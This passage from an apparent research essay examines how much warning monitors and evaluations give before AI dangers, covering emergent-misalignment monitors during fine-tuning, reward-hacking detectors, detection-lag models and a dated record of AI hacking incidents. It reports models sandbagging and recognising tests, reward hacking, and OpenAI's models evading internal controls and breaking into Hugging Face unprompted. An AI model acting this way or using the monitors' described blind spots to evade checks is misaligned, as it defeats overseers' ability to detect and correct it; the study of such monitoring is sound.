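An alarm based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the 30 models equally well, but it typically fired only 50 training steps before induction, compared with 975 for the component. A high correlation between an alarm and an event is therefore weak evidence of how much warning the alarm gives.

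Howe also trained models that could never learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm did not go off for any of them. He then designed an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off for all ten models that were trained on it and could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early behavioural sign. Evaluators of large models have no comparable set of systems known to be incapable of scheming, and they don't know which internal components scheming depends on.

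Newer models also make Apollo's back-test harder to repeat. In September 2025 Apollo Research found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed and often recognised that it was being tested. In May 2026 it found the highest rate of such recognition so far in Meta's Muse Spark. A sufficiently capable schemer would pass the direct test by behaving well, and the back-test would then count a correct precursor alarm as false. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) suggests monitoring real-world incidents, partly because deception can undermine laboratory tests. Back-tests could use these incidents as an event that does not depend on how a model behaves when tested, although the date of the first known incident would still depend on when people started looking.

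## Monitoring fine-tuning for misalignment: lead time counted in training steps

Apollo's back-test compared the scores of finished models, so it gave no date for either the alarm or the danger. Both are easier to date within a single training run, because researchers can save a copy of the model every few steps, run the alarm and the danger test on each copy, and see which crosses its threshold first. A 2026 study did this for emergent misalignment and found that the alarm usually came at the same time as the danger.

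Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful medical advice also recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. It is also uneven, and some questions bring out far more misbehaviour than others, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

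### How the monitor works

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that measures a model's internal activity instead of checking its answers. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five instructions that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. They used the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases as the direction for that trait.

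Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, they put 115 neutral questions to the model and averaged its activity again. The drift along a trait at step k is then:

drift = (h_k − h_0) · d

Here h_k is the average activity at step k, h_0 is the average before fine-tuning, and d is the trait's direction, scaled to length one. A random forest (a type of statistical model), fitted separately for each language model, predicts the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven drifts.

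The researchers fitted the monitor on 48 training runs and tested it on 36 others. The test runs covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three new datasets and three random seeds. The datasets contained risky financial advice; subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice; and number sequences with negative associations.

To measure the danger itself, the researchers asked the model 72 open-ended questions at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). GPT-4o graded the answers, leaving aside refusals, code and incoherent text, which the researchers excluded. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of the remaining answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised a flag if it predicted a share above 6 per cent.

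This monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). One based on training loss, the usual measure of progress in training, missed 47 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 44 per cent.

The monitor also measures more than how far training has changed the model. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on either reckless or careful answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the careful answers moved the Llama model's activity 72 per cent as far as training on the reckless ones, but the monitor flagged none of the 12 careful runs at the end of training.

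### Twenty of 24 runs, or less than half a step

In 24 of the 36 test runs, both the predicted and the measured rate crossed 6 per cent. The alarm came early in 4 of these runs, late in 4, and at the same checkpoint as the danger in 16. The same results can sound very different:

| Description | Result |
|---|---|
| Alarm at or before the danger | 20 of 24 runs |
| Alarm at or after the danger | 20 of 24 runs |
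| Alarm before the danger | 4 of 24 runs |
| Mean lead time, all 24 runs | 0.4 steps |
| Median lead time, all 24 runs | 0 steps |
| Mean lead time, early alarms only | 12.5 steps |

Nghiem and colleagues use the first description in their introduction, but they also report the mean and median. They conclude that the monitor is mainly a way to screen checkpoints using little compute and does not consistently give advance warning.

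The figure of 12.5 steps in the last row is reconstructed from the published summary figures. With a check every 10 steps, lead times are multiples of 10, and the published range is −10 to +20, so the four late alarms must each have been 10 steps late. A mean of 0.4 over 24 runs implies a total of 10 steps, so the four early alarms must add up to 50. The only combination that fits is 10, 10, 10 and 20.

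The error counts confirm this. An alarm that is 10 steps early produces one false flag, and one that is 20 steps early produces two, so the early alarms account for all five false flags. The four late alarms account for all four misses. The mean lead time follows directly from the errors:

mean lead time = 10 × (5 − 4) / 24 ≈ 0.4 steps

A monitor that classified every checkpoint correctly would therefore have a lead time of zero in every run. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor to the current rate of misaligned answers, so an early alarm counts as an error. To get earlier alarms, researchers could fit the monitor to the rate some steps ahead. De Negri and colleagues did something similar when they trained monitors for repetitive text to react from 256 tokens before the repetition began.

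All four early alarms came from the financial advice dataset, three with Llama and one with Qwen. Three of the four late alarms came from Gemma on the subtly wrong advice. Runs this similar are weaker evidence than unrelated ones, as with the related models in Apollo's back-test. Even if all 24 runs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean lead time is about −2.5 to +3.3 steps.

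### What happens between checks

Suppose a model is safe at step 40 and dangerous at step 50. It crossed the threshold somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. Statisticians call this *interval censoring*. The date of the alarm has the same uncertainty, so with checks every 10 steps:

reported lead time − 10 < true lead time < reported lead time + 10

In the 16 runs with a reported lead time of zero, the alarm could have come almost 10 steps before or after the danger. A reported lead of 10 steps could be anywhere from 1 to 19. If the crossings are spread evenly and independently between checks, most of these errors cancel out in the average, and the 10-step spacing adds a standard error of only about 0.8 steps to the mean. In the worst case, the true mean could be anywhere from −9.6 to +10.4 steps.

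Researchers must also choose which end of the interval to use as the date. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) identifies the last checkpoint before misalignment appears. If Nghiem and colleagues had dated the danger that way, while still dating the alarm from the first flag, every lead time would have been 10 steps shorter and the mean would have been −9.6 steps.

The small number of questions adds further uncertainty about when the model becomes dangerous. If all 72 answers count, four misaligned answers are 5.6 per cent and five are 6.9 per cent, so a single answer can decide whether a checkpoint is classed as dangerous. A model whose true rate is 4 per cent would give at least five misaligned answers about one time in six. When the true rate rises slowly, such chance results tend to make the first recorded crossing earlier, which shortens the lead time. A longer questionnaire could therefore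 lengthen the measured lead time even if the monitor stayed the same.

Checks every 10 steps can also be too far apart to show any warning. The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and drift built up over roughly 60 steps. When the researchers trained all the weights, drift levelled off within the first 10 steps. If misbehaviour appears as quickly, a check that first runs at step 10 cannot warn of it in advance.

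Even the size of a step can vary. In Howe's experiments with very small models, halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, made the gap between the warning sign and the new ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. The warning sign still came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability. A developer could therefore double a lead time measured in steps just by training more slowly. Reporting the lead time as a share of the time to the event, along with the hours it represents, would prevent this.

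### Runs with only one date

A run with an event but no alarm, or an alarm but no event, has no lead time, so averages usually leave it out.

The exclusions did no harm in the main test because all 12 excluded runs used the number sequences, which never made these models dangerous, and the monitor never flagged those runs. But the same rule could hide a complete failure. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on the four smaller models and applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. A table of lead times would have had almost no entries to reveal this.

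An average over successful alarms can favour a method that misses most failures. De Negri and colleagues compared their Llama monitor with alarms that fired at random, and allowed each to flag 1 per cent of healthy responses. The monitor fired on 97 per cent of failing responses, and the random alarms on only 7 per cent. Of the alarms on failing responses, 32 per cent of the random ones came before the repetition began, compared with 18 per cent of the monitor's. As a share of all failing responses, early alarms were about 2 per cent for the random method and 18 per cent for the monitor.

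The same problem affects studies of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how accurately different detectors could date its start in six training runs. A simple monitor that judged each step separately was wrong by a total of 217 steps, but this total covers only the three runs in which it detected reward hacking. A coding agent using Claude Opus detected it in all six runs and was wrong by a total of 274 steps. The average error per detected run was 72 steps for the monitor and 46 for the agent. The researchers mark the partial totals and list the misses beside them. They also give the start of reward hacking as a range, such as steps 301 to 443 in one run, because it depends on the thresholds used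 to define it.

Another option is to keep runs without an event and give them an artificial date. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when at least half of a model's attempts at coding tasks will involve reward hacking. If a run never reaches that point, the paper uses the last training step as the date. This keeps the safest runs in the data but dates the event too early. A better method would record only that the event had not happened by the last step, which is all anyone can record for a danger that has never occurred.

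Their predictions also show why lead time cannot be the only measure. They make each prediction before training starts, so the warning is as long as the time to the event, however inaccurate the prediction is. The error is the useful figure, and the predicted median date was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Estimates of the date from five real runs of the same training recipe had an error of 23.5 per cent.

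### Lowering only the alarm threshold

Using 6 per cent as both the alarm threshold and the danger threshold limits how far anyone can tune the lead time. Suppose the monitor predicts rates of 2, 4, 5 and 7 per cent at steps 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the measured rate first exceeds 6 per cent at step 50. With the alarm threshold at 6 per cent, the lead time is zero. If the evaluators lower only that threshold to 3 per cent, the alarm comes at step 30 and the lead time is 20 steps. Lowering the alarm threshold never delays the first alarm, so in runs where both thresholds were already crossed, the lead time can only stay the same or grow.

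Lowering the alarm threshold produces more false alarms. In the extreme sports experiment, the monitor's final predictions for the careful runs averaged 4.3 per cent for Mistral, 3.4 for Llama, 2.5 for Qwen and 0.6 for Gemma, with very little variation between seeds. The measured rate was 0.5 per cent for Qwen and zero for the others. A threshold of 4 per cent would have flagged all three careful Mistral runs. A threshold of 3 per cent would have flagged 6 of the 12 careful runs, and 2 per cent would have flagged 9.

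De Negri and colleagues measured how the lead time changes. They set each threshold by the share of healthy responses allowed to raise a false alarm. The table gives the median distance from the first alarm to the start of the repetition for monitors that read the model's unmodified activity.

| False alarms allowed | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 tokens late | 250 tokens late | 300 tokens late |
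| 5% | 172 tokens early | 137 tokens early | 108 tokens late |
| 10% | 253 tokens early | 368 tokens early | 57 tokens late |

The Llama monitor goes from 250 tokens late to 368 early without any retraining. It warns much earlier than the Apertus monitor in the last row, but later when the limit on false alarms is 1 or 5 per cent, so the last row alone could mislead a reader. Lead times are comparable only at the same false alarm rate. As with sepsis, they also depend on how researchers date the event. Here they date it to the first token of the first loop, before a reader could see any repetition.

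### What a simultaneous alarm is good for

A monitor that raises the alarm only when the danger appears can still alert developers much sooner than they would otherwise have found out. Suppose the alarm and the danger both come at step 50, but the developers had planned to test the model's answers only when training ended at step 120. The reported lead time is zero, but the net lead time is 70 steps, so the reported figure understates the monitor's benefit.

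The monitor is practical to run often because it only has to process 115 questions, without generating any answers. The behavioural test requires up to 72 full answers at each checkpoint and two GPT-4o gradings for each answer, one for alignment and one for coherence. Developers can run the monitor throughout training and save the behavioural test for checkpoints that it flags.

Calibration, however, requires many behavioural tests. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues tested 156 checkpoints from 12 training runs. Using the monitor on a later run with 13 checkpoints saves at most 13 tests, so it would take at least 12 such runs to save as many tests as calibration used, not counting the compute needed for the calibration runs themselves.

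An alarm during fine-tuning also leaves more time to respond than the step count suggests. If nobody is using the model when it becomes misaligned at step 50, it has not yet harmed anyone, and developers can stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. They may lose little by doing so. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models had learned on average 93 per cent of the intended task before misalignment appeared. If the developers would have tested the finished model and rejected it anyway, the alarm mainly saves computing time. It improves safety if they would have released the model untested, or if the final test would have missed the problem.

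These benefits depend on the monitor working under new conditions. On the larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4 per cent of them afterwards. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, it missed none even without recalibration. When the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, the monitor missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints.

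*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also provides evidence against relying on drift in general. It found that internal drift rose and fell throughout training whether a model was becoming more or less aligned, and that minor features of the training data strongly affected the misbehaviour. Its measure of drift may differ from the seven-trait profile, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

The monitor never raised an alarm at any tested threshold on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not give a reliable balance between misses and false alarms. The monitor measures change since fine-tuning began, and in those runs the dangerous change had happened before the first measurement.

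## A simulation of testing budgets: alarms that start late

Like the fine-tuning monitor, tests of finished models can raise the alarm too late if they are weak, the money for hard tasks has run out, or nobody publishes the results for months. *Detection lag* is the time between the date an AI system crosses a danger threshold and the date a test shows this. In screening terms, it is the part of the sojourn time that passes before a test finds the tumour. Nobody can observe the crossing, so researchers study detection lag mainly with mathematical models.

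### How the detection model works

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, order tests on a single scale y by the severity of the danger they can reveal. The *test sensitivity* r(y) is the rate at which tests at level y detect that a system has reached that level. A system at level y_t fails every test above y_t.

In a thin slice of the scale, of width du, the tests detect something with probability r(u)du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the slices between y and y_t gives the probability that the highest danger detected is no greater than y:

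F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to y_t

A crossing of the threshold y* goes unnoticed only if every test between y* and y_t misses. If sensitivity has a constant value k, the integral is k times the distance past the threshold, so:

chance of having noticed the crossing = 1 − exp(−k × (y_t − y*))

Suppose k is 2 and danger grows by one unit a year. Six months after crossing the threshold, the system is half a unit past it, and the chance that a test has shown the crossing is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. The chance is 39 per cent after three months and 86 per cent after a year. The mean lag is 1/k years, or six months.

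If danger grows twice as fast and the tests are just as sensitive at each level of danger, the mean lag halves to three months. But the system is still, on average, half a unit past the threshold when anyone notices. A shorter lag in months can therefore result from faster AI progress rather than better tests.

### When a test also dates the danger

Bova and colleagues model a single threshold, but their formula also applies when one test raises the alarm and another marks the event, as in Apollo's back-test. Suppose systems cross the precursor threshold exactly 12 months before the dangerous one, danger grows by one unit a year, and each test eventually detects that its threshold has been crossed.

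| | Mean lag of precursor test | Mean lag of direct test | Mean reported lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests strong (k = 2) | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Direct test weak (k = 0.5) | 6 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| Precursor test weak (k = 0.5) | 24 months | 6 months | −6 months |

The reported lead time equals the true gap plus the direct test's lag minus the precursor test's lag. A weak direct test makes the warning look two and a half times as long as it was. With a weak precursor test, the alarm seems to come after the danger, even though the precursor ability appeared a year earlier.

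### A lag that shrinks as testing gets worse

In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is level 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and danger grows by one unit per time step, taken here as a year. With weak but even testing across the scale, evaluators miss the crossing just under 10 per cent of the time. With almost no testing above level 6, they miss it 40 per cent of the time. Yet the expected lag falls from 1.5 years to 1.27, because the paper averages only over crossings that the tests detect.

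A sensitivity of 0.5, dropping to 0.1 above level 6, reproduces these figures and allows other measures of the delay to be calculated:

| | Even testing | Few tests above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings never noticed | 8% | 41% |
| Mean lag, noticed crossings only | 1.55 years | 1.27 years |
| Median lag, noticed crossings only | 1.23 years | 0.70 years |
| Median lag, all crossings | 1.39 years | 2.93 years |

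With fewer tests, most late detections become misses. The average excludes misses, so the detections left in it are mostly early ones. Leaving out fine-tuning runs with only one date has the same effect. When all crossings are counted, the median delay more than doubles. The paper reminds readers in a footnote that the miss rate is higher, but anyone who quotes only the expected lag would conclude that fewer tests made detection faster.

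The expected lag is even more misleading when the threshold is moved into the range with few tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises above 80 per cent, but the expected lag stays around one year. We can learn very little about the tests from this average, because with sensitivity this low, the few detections are spread almost evenly over the last two units of the scale, so they must average about one.

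### What happens when money is short

Bova (2025) simulated evaluations on a limited budget in a second paper, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*. The simulation measured ability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's early data showed time horizons doubling roughly every seven months. Bova projected that trend from 2025 to 2030 and simulated an evaluation every three months.

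In the same data, the cost of running an AI system on a task roughly doubles when the task takes a human twice as long. A full evaluation in the simulation covers tasks on which the system's success rate ranges from 90 to 10 per cent. When the budget is too small, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

Because of this cost rule, most of the money goes on the longest tasks. Suppose a full evaluation spreads its tasks evenly across the doublings in length from 1 hour to 64 hours. Evaluators can afford tasks of up to about 32 hours with half the budget, and still up to about 7 hours with a tenth of it.

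The alarm threshold is a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, which is about 12 days of unbroken work, or seven 40-hour weeks. It appears incorrectly as "220 seconds" in some copies of the paper. Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a system had reached the threshold. The first fits a curve of success rate against task length, as METR does, and finds the length at which success is 50 per cent. The second adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a set score.

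A simplified example with a fixed set of five tasks shows why the choice matters. The tasks take humans 2^16, 2^18, 2^20, 2^22 and 2^24 seconds, and each task's weight is its exponent. A system exactly at the threshold succeeds on 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10 per cent of attempts, which gives it a weighted score of 45.8 out of 100. The evaluators set the alarm at that score and keep it there when they drop tasks.

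| Tasks kept | Share of full cost | Highest possible score | Weighted-score alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 100 | on time |
| Four easiest | 25% | 76 | 2 months late |
| Three easiest | 6% | 54 | 12 months late |
| Two easiest | 1.5% | 34 | never |

With only the two easiest tasks, even a system that solves everything scores 34. A curve fitted to the same two tasks would still give the correct horizon, since success rates of 90 and 75 per cent are enough to locate the point where the curve reaches 50 per cent. In practice the estimate would be noisy, because evaluators run each task only a few times.

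Bova's simulation showed the same pattern. The fitted curve detected the crossing on time even after large budget cuts, but the weighted score needed close to the full budget to work well. As the budget shrank, its alarm came late, and in a growing share of runs it never came.

Bova's median lag covers only the runs in which detection happens, so it also leaves out the misses, which become more common as the budget shrinks. The median lag therefore probably understates the weighted score's disadvantage. If more than half of all runs had no alarm by 2030, the median over all runs would be "later than 2030".

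### Whether the fitted curve would do as well in practice

The simulation favours the fitted curve by design. The simulated systems' success rates follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, and the estimator assumes a curve of the same shape, so extrapolation works from easy tasks to hard ones that nobody has tested.

Real data fit the curve less neatly. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR fitted other reasonable curves to recent AI systems' results, which lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a 35 per cent reduction delays an alarm by more than four months. METR also replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the original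 curve shallower and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks.

Reaching Bova's threshold would also have required a long extrapolation. In March 2026 none of METR's tasks took more than 30 hours, about a tenth of the 291-hour threshold (2^20 seconds). The simulation counts only the cost of running the AI system, but long tasks are also expensive to calibrate because that means paying skilled people to complete them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of those.

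Newer systems have made the problem worse. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested Astra without written reasoning on 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, so the usual curve fitted less well. To get a rough estimate, the testers added invented results for longer tasks. METR has since introduced longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

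An alarm needs an accurate level as well as an accurate trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every seven months, a shift that large would move the alarm date by more than eight months.

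### One scale, and nothing hidden

Both of Bova's models assume that a single number can rank how hard or dangerous a task is. METR's version of this assumption is that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They allowed the relationship to curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. A threshold just above such a flat stretch could give little warning, because a small improvement would take a system across it.

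Outside that range the line was close to straight, so the available data support Bova's extrapolation, but they cover mainly software tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A system could be far past a threshold in hacking and well short of one in biology, so each danger needs its own scale. Bova and colleagues add that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, which a single scale does not capture.

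The 2024 model also assumes that a miss at one level does not make a miss at the next level more likely. A system that deliberately underperforms breaks this assumption, because it can fail all the tests together. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of hiding its ability from every test. With k at 2, the chance of noticing the crossing within six months drops from 63 to 51 per cent, and it never rises above 80 per cent however long testing continues. Bova and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the reasons that sensitivity may fall at higher levels of danger, but their worked examples do not include it.

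They also rule out false alarms. With real tests, which can produce them, an alarm may come before the crossing.

### From testing to publication

A result can also remain unpublished after the test has worked. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time horizon evaluation and check it for cheating, and says there can be a "significant gap" between starting a measurement and publishing it. It skips some systems altogether. After its May 2026 update, its list of recent systems without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

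Academic papers test systems that are further behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited evaluations in medicine, law, coding and other fields using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the system tested and the best one publicly available at the time was 10.45 points. That is roughly 30 per cent more than the difference in score between Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

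The size of the gap depends heavily on when the testing took place, which only 18.4 per cent of the full texts state. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication.

| Assumed or stated test date | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
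| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 |

The first three rows use a stated date where one exists. The papers in the last row may differ from the others in more than their reporting, so 3.52 is not simply a corrected version of 10.45. Gringras and Salahshoor also warn against attributing the gap to peer review, since cost or access may lead researchers to choose older systems.

Evidence from medicine supports that caution. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time from the release of the newest AI system named in a study to the study's publication. The mean rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). But 62 per cent of the trials had tested a discontinued family of systems,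 compared with 16 per cent of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than preprints, although there were only 22 such trials. So faster publication alone would not close the gap.

These papers mostly measure usefulness in ordinary work, so they are only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous abilities. Developers can also act on their own results before publishing them. But regulators and others who depend on published results fall further behind during a fixed delay as progress speeds up. If the time horizon of the best systems doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 while a result waits six months for publication. It grows by a factor of 3.2 at the newer rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, which Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update.

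## AI hacking ability: from test results to real incidents and open models

Bova's simulations relied on assumptions about when a system crosses a danger threshold. For hacking, analysts can now calculate warning times from the public dates of real test results, incidents and downloadable model releases. The answers range from a warning almost six months before the event to one nearly eleven months after it, depending on which result analysts count as the warning and which occurrence they count as the event.

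### Tests and incidents since September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that a few attacks had succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company had recently cited its evaluations, which showed hacking ability doubling in six months, as evidence that AI was becoming useful to hackers.

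Much stronger results followed in spring 2026. On 6 March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company would not release the model generally until it had better safeguards. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did very well that month. Together the two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured, according to AISI's *How Far Behind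 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

In June 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected AI models capable of serious cyber harm to be publicly available within months (Stanciuc, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*, 23 June 2026).

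Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. Starting on 11 July, the models gained control of Hugging Face servers and then obtained some private data. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

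OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, and METR published a separate investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's investigation. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the public record was still incomplete after both reports.

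Also in August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's hacking ability to that of Mythos Preview.

Several of these events have more than one date:

| | When it happened | When insiders knew | When the public knew |
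|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | by mid-September 2025 | mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Mythos Preview finds flaws in real software | from February 2026 | from February 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's models get around controls inside the company | from 12 May 2026 | late May (one team) | by 26 August 2026 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | from 11 July 2026 | by 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's part |

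The February date comes from the May version of Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws its models have found. Anthropic's staff therefore knew of Mythos Preview's ability 38 to 65 days before the public did. Dating the espionage campaign by its disclosure adds about 59 days to the warning time of any earlier test. Dating sepsis late lengthened the Epic alarm's warning time in the same way.

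### Twelve warning times from one record

The next table gives the number of days from four possible signals to three possible events. A minus sign means the signal came after the event. Mid-September is taken as the 15th, and the last column gives a range to allow for any release date in August.

| Signal | Espionage campaign (mid-September 2025) | Hugging Face break-in (11 July 2026) | Release of GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
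|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's Firefox results (6 March) | −172 | 127 | 148 to 178 |
| Mythos Preview announced (7 April) | −204 | 95 | 116 to 146 |
| Five Eyes warning reported (23 June) | −281 | 18 | 39 to 69 |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical ability in Astra (7 August) | −326 | −27 | −6 to 24 |

Only the Astra finding refers to a threshold that a developer had defined in advance, and it came 27 days after the Hugging Face break-in. The other three are signals only in hindsight. Anthropic's 2025 evaluations might be a fifth candidate, but the company wrote in November only that it had "recently" drawn its conclusion from them, which could mean before or after mid-September. The Five Eyes warning may not be an independent signal, since AISI says the April test results prompted international warnings.

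The date of a warning also depends on how many tokens evaluators let a model use. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. The study found that this task length doubles every 5.7 months, so raising the limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress (log₂(10.5/3.1) × 5.7). If earlier models gained as much from extra tokens, testing them with the higher limit would have triggered a warning set at a fixed task length about ten months sooner.

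Most of the twelve figures pair a signal with an event it didn't really concern. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it feared that attackers would soon have similar tools. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any human asking them to, so the break-in depended on their inclination as well as their ability, as scores on Apollo's scheming tests do. The 95 days between the two dates are therefore a poor measure of how well the Mythos results predicted the break-in. The announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3 are the best match, because Anthropic said in April that such abilities would soon spread. The reported lead time between them is about four to five months.

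### Whether a test gave notice first

The reported lead time for GLM-5.3 includes any notice people would have had without the Mythos announcement. For Anthropic's staff, formal tests may have added very little. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a standard hacking benchmark, against 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. But by then staff had been using the model on real software since February, and anyone who watched it find serious flaws would have recognised the danger without a benchmark.

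The Mythos announcement gave people outside Anthropic some warning, though perhaps not much. AISI recorded a similarly large jump for GPT-5.5 in the same month. If that result alone would have alerted governments and software companies, the announcement gave them at most 23 days of extra warning, the time from 7 April to the end of the month. It probably had more effect than the extra time alone would have, because Anthropic also offered access to the model and a plan for using it.

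Anthropic's staff found the espionage campaign by monitoring how customers used Claude, and there is no sign that a capability test came first. The company's evaluations may have made staff more watchful, but it doesn't claim this.

The Hugging Face incident arose during the evaluation itself, so the score could not have served as a warning. Another sign came on 12 May, 60 days before the break-in, when the models first got around OpenAI's controls. One internal team noticed unauthorised activity in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The outage that made the problem obvious began on 4 July, only seven days before. The leaders who responded to it didn't know how significant the earlier activity was, so the six weeks of notice gave almost no protection.

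OpenAI's alert on 19 July also has a negative net lead time, because it came three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the break-in. The alert did lead OpenAI to stop evaluations that were still running and later to lock away the model chiefly responsible.

Changes in how developers test may make such cases more common. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a test before release can give good notice of misuse by customers but no notice of an incident like this one.

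OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The break-in is the event in the table, but for anyone worried about a worse incident, it is also an early warning, and the lead time to that incident would be counted from July 2026.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

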